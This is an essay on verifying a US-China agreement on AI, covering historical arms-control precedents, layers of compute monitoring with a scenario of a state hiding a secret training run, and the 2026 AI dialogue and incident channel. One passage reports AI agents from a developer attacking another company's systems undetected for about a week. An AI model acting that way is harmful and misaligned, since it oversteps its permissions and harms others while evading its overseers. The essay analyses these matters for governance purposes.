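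*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 paper by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, draws lessons for AI from the episode. As Hatz summarises their account, support for the plan eroded because of growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. They also think secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, points out that Soviet spies got into the American bomb project anyway. If these accounts are right, American secrecy damaged trust without protecting the American lead for long.

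The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an earlier American draft, partly addressed the problem of who goes first. It proposed spreading the atomic plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each country seized the plants on its soil, none would have a large head start. A joint AI project could divide its data centres in the same way. Dividing the model weights would be harder, because a country needs only one copy to run the model.

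The Soviet Union saw the plan as unfair, and that may be the most useful lesson for AI. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. A limit on training that took effect tomorrow would leave American companies with the strongest models, so China would probably want something in return, such as chips or access to those models.

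### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided the argument over inspection by leaving inspections out. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought such weapons had little military use, so a ban that nobody could check seemed to carry little risk.

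The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly did civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

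Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The objection was partly right, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the staff can clean it before inspectors arrive.

Data centres pose a similar problem because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model on the same day. But frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so it is much harder to hide than a few tanks.

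### Following one undeclared training run

Two studies from 2025 examine how states might use these physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, was similarly hopeful about verifying many possible agreements, even on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

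Suppose the United States and China agree that developers must declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations. A developer in one country, with its government's quiet support, plans a secret run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, the run takes about 58 days. The chips cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, and they and their cooling draw roughly 28 megawatts.

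A registry could compare the chips that manufacturers have sold with those that inspectors have found in declared data centres. A developer might try to evade this check by buying 500 chips through each of 40 small companies. If the registry covers five million chips, the missing 20,000 would be 0.4% of the total, a gap that breakages and clerical errors could also explain. It would justify further investigation but would not prove that anyone had hidden chips.

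The records also have to cover every manufacturer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As that effort succeeds, American sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and China would have to share its own factories' records. A developer can also rent chips in a third country, so the registry would need to record who uses each large cluster as well as who owns it.

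**Power and satellite data.** Analysts can see a new data centre's building, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images. A developer trying to avoid detection could instead install the chips in an old aluminium smelter that already uses 500 megawatts. The chips would add less than 6% to the load, and even an analyst with the smelter's meter readings could not tell what caused the increase. Power and satellite data reveal little about anyone's models, but a map of a country's data centres could also serve as a list of targets, and governments that take threats of sabotage seriously may refuse to supply one.

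If the missing chips and the extra power both point to the smelter, the other country can ask to inspect it for a data centre. Inspectors who get inside will quickly recognise 20,000 chips. But the host will try to delay them, and a model with a trillion weights fits on a single large hard drive. If the dispute over access lasts two months, the host may have moved the model by the time the inspectors find the chips.

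The developer could more easily hide the training in a declared data centre that supposedly only serves customers, where the chips are all registered, the power bill is normal, and a visitor would see nothing odd. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions needs much smaller groups, so a device on the network cables could reveal the difference or limit the traffic between groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, on the grounds that reliable checks will probably require it.

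AI chips could help rival states check compliance with an agreement. A chip with a secret key can return a signed reply to a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A more advanced chip could keep a signed record of its work that would expose a secret training run. Some AI chips can already prove which software they are running, but nobody has shown that such features would withstand tampering by a government with the chip in its laboratory. Each side would also suspect the other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied building any.

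**Records of training runs.** Developers could keep a log of how they use their chips, with sealed copies of the code, data and intermediate weights. Inspectors would choose pieces of the logged work at random, run them again and compare the results. If a secret run accounts for 5% of the pieces and its entries are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Rerunning the work could expose a company's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen on a sealed machine that both sides had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. Researchers have not yet made this work in practice, partly because different chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation.

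**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Perhaps 200 engineers, managers and officials know about the run. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 18%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth in a police state. Many people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet its first senior defector came 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Interviewing staff abroad, with their families safe, might help, but a host government could reasonably fear that the interviewers were recruiting spies.

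The times below are rough estimates, because nobody has built most of this system.

| Layer | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Does it exist today? | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Missing or undeclared chips | Customers and total computing power | Partly, in sales and export records | Months for large clusters, over a year for small ones |
| Power and satellite data | Large undeclared sites | Location and size of data centres | Satellites do; shared meter data does not | Months |
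| Data-centre inspection | Hidden chips, and training disguised as ordinary use | Layout, equipment and traffic patterns | Only in other fields, such as nuclear power | About a year for visits, longer for monitoring devices |
| On-chip measures | A chip's location and perhaps its work | Location and use of each chip | Some parts do | Several years, since old chips stay in use |
| Records of training runs | False accounts of what chips did | Code, data and weights, unless sealed | Only as companies' own logs | One to three years of research |
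| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever staff know | Some national protections do | Months to open a channel, years to earn trust |

The main reason to combine these layers is that they catch different kinds of cheating. They are less independent when a government is behind the cheating, because the same ministry could falsify the chip registry, alter the power data and threaten the staff. Foreign intelligence services would then matter a great deal, as they do in finding secret nuclear sites.

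Inspectors also need to detect violations quickly, which is why MIRI's draft treaty requires continuous monitoring at large sites. With 200,000 chips instead of 20,000, the secret run would take less than six days. An inspector who proves a violation a month later can justify sanctions, but cannot be sure of finding every copy of the weights.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have not agreed on any of these checks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, China's Ministry of Commerce said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both official texts:

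| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

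The texts match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference may only be one of taste, but it could matter if the two sides later disagree about whether a fault in an ordinary AI system is serious enough to report.

During the same visit, China and the US agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the White House soon made clear that it wanted the talks to stay narrow. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because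 it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

Bessent had said that the channel should let either government swiftly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public document yet explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

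In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until about a week after it began. If they had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead, the company might have noticed within days and suspected an American attack, before Washington had anything to report. The channel should therefore carry questions from the victim as well as warnings from the country responsible. An American denial would not be very convincing by itself, since a deliberate attacker would deny it too. Technical records that Chinese investigators could compare with their own would be more convincing.

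A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for the missing definition. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement might list a few clear cases, such as an agent that is loose on foreign networks and that its developer cannot stop.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

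Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

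China's published account was vaguer and described no specific safety mechanism. According to that account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI safe and under human control, and Trump called for cooperation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of the AI dialogue due that month. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and include an exchange of methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Later reports describe a conversation between the two leaders but do not mention such an exchange.

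Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the things analysts think could strain the truce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Shared danger and distrust

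People who think agreement is possible stress that neither government would gain from an AI system that nobody controls. Bessent argued similarly when he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks. Sceptics answer that the two governments do not see the danger as shared. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem. Bessent also called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

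Both views can be partly right, because the amount of checking an agreement needs depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by cheating. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and expects to lose 50 if the other side discovers it. It will keep its promise only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If its advisers persuade it that the project might escape its control, so that cheating is worth only 10, a chance above one-sixth is enough. Fear of losing control could therefore make an agreement work with imperfect inspection. But even good inspection would be inadequate if a government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything.

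The numbers are invented, but the nuclear record fits the general pattern. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They doubt that a comparable agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

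Distrust has also shaped agreements without preventing them. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect tests without entering the other's territory, and they went on testing underground for decades. American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987. That was 41 years after Baruch's speech, and a similar delay would be far too long if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

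Distrust can also prevent states from helping each other with safety. Hatz describes work by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation that risked exposing sensitive information. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that the United States and China could begin by exchanging technical information that reveals no sensitive details. This would probably include a shared list of reportable incidents, and might include a standard test for deceptive behavior in models. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal workings might be too sensitive to share if explaining it revealed how the model works.

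By contrast, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would be extremely hard to verify. It concerns some of the gravest decisions a government can make, but no satellite or chip registry could show whether a person had considered a strike before approving it or had merely pressed a button seconds after the software recommended it. That makes it more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the 1963 test ban.
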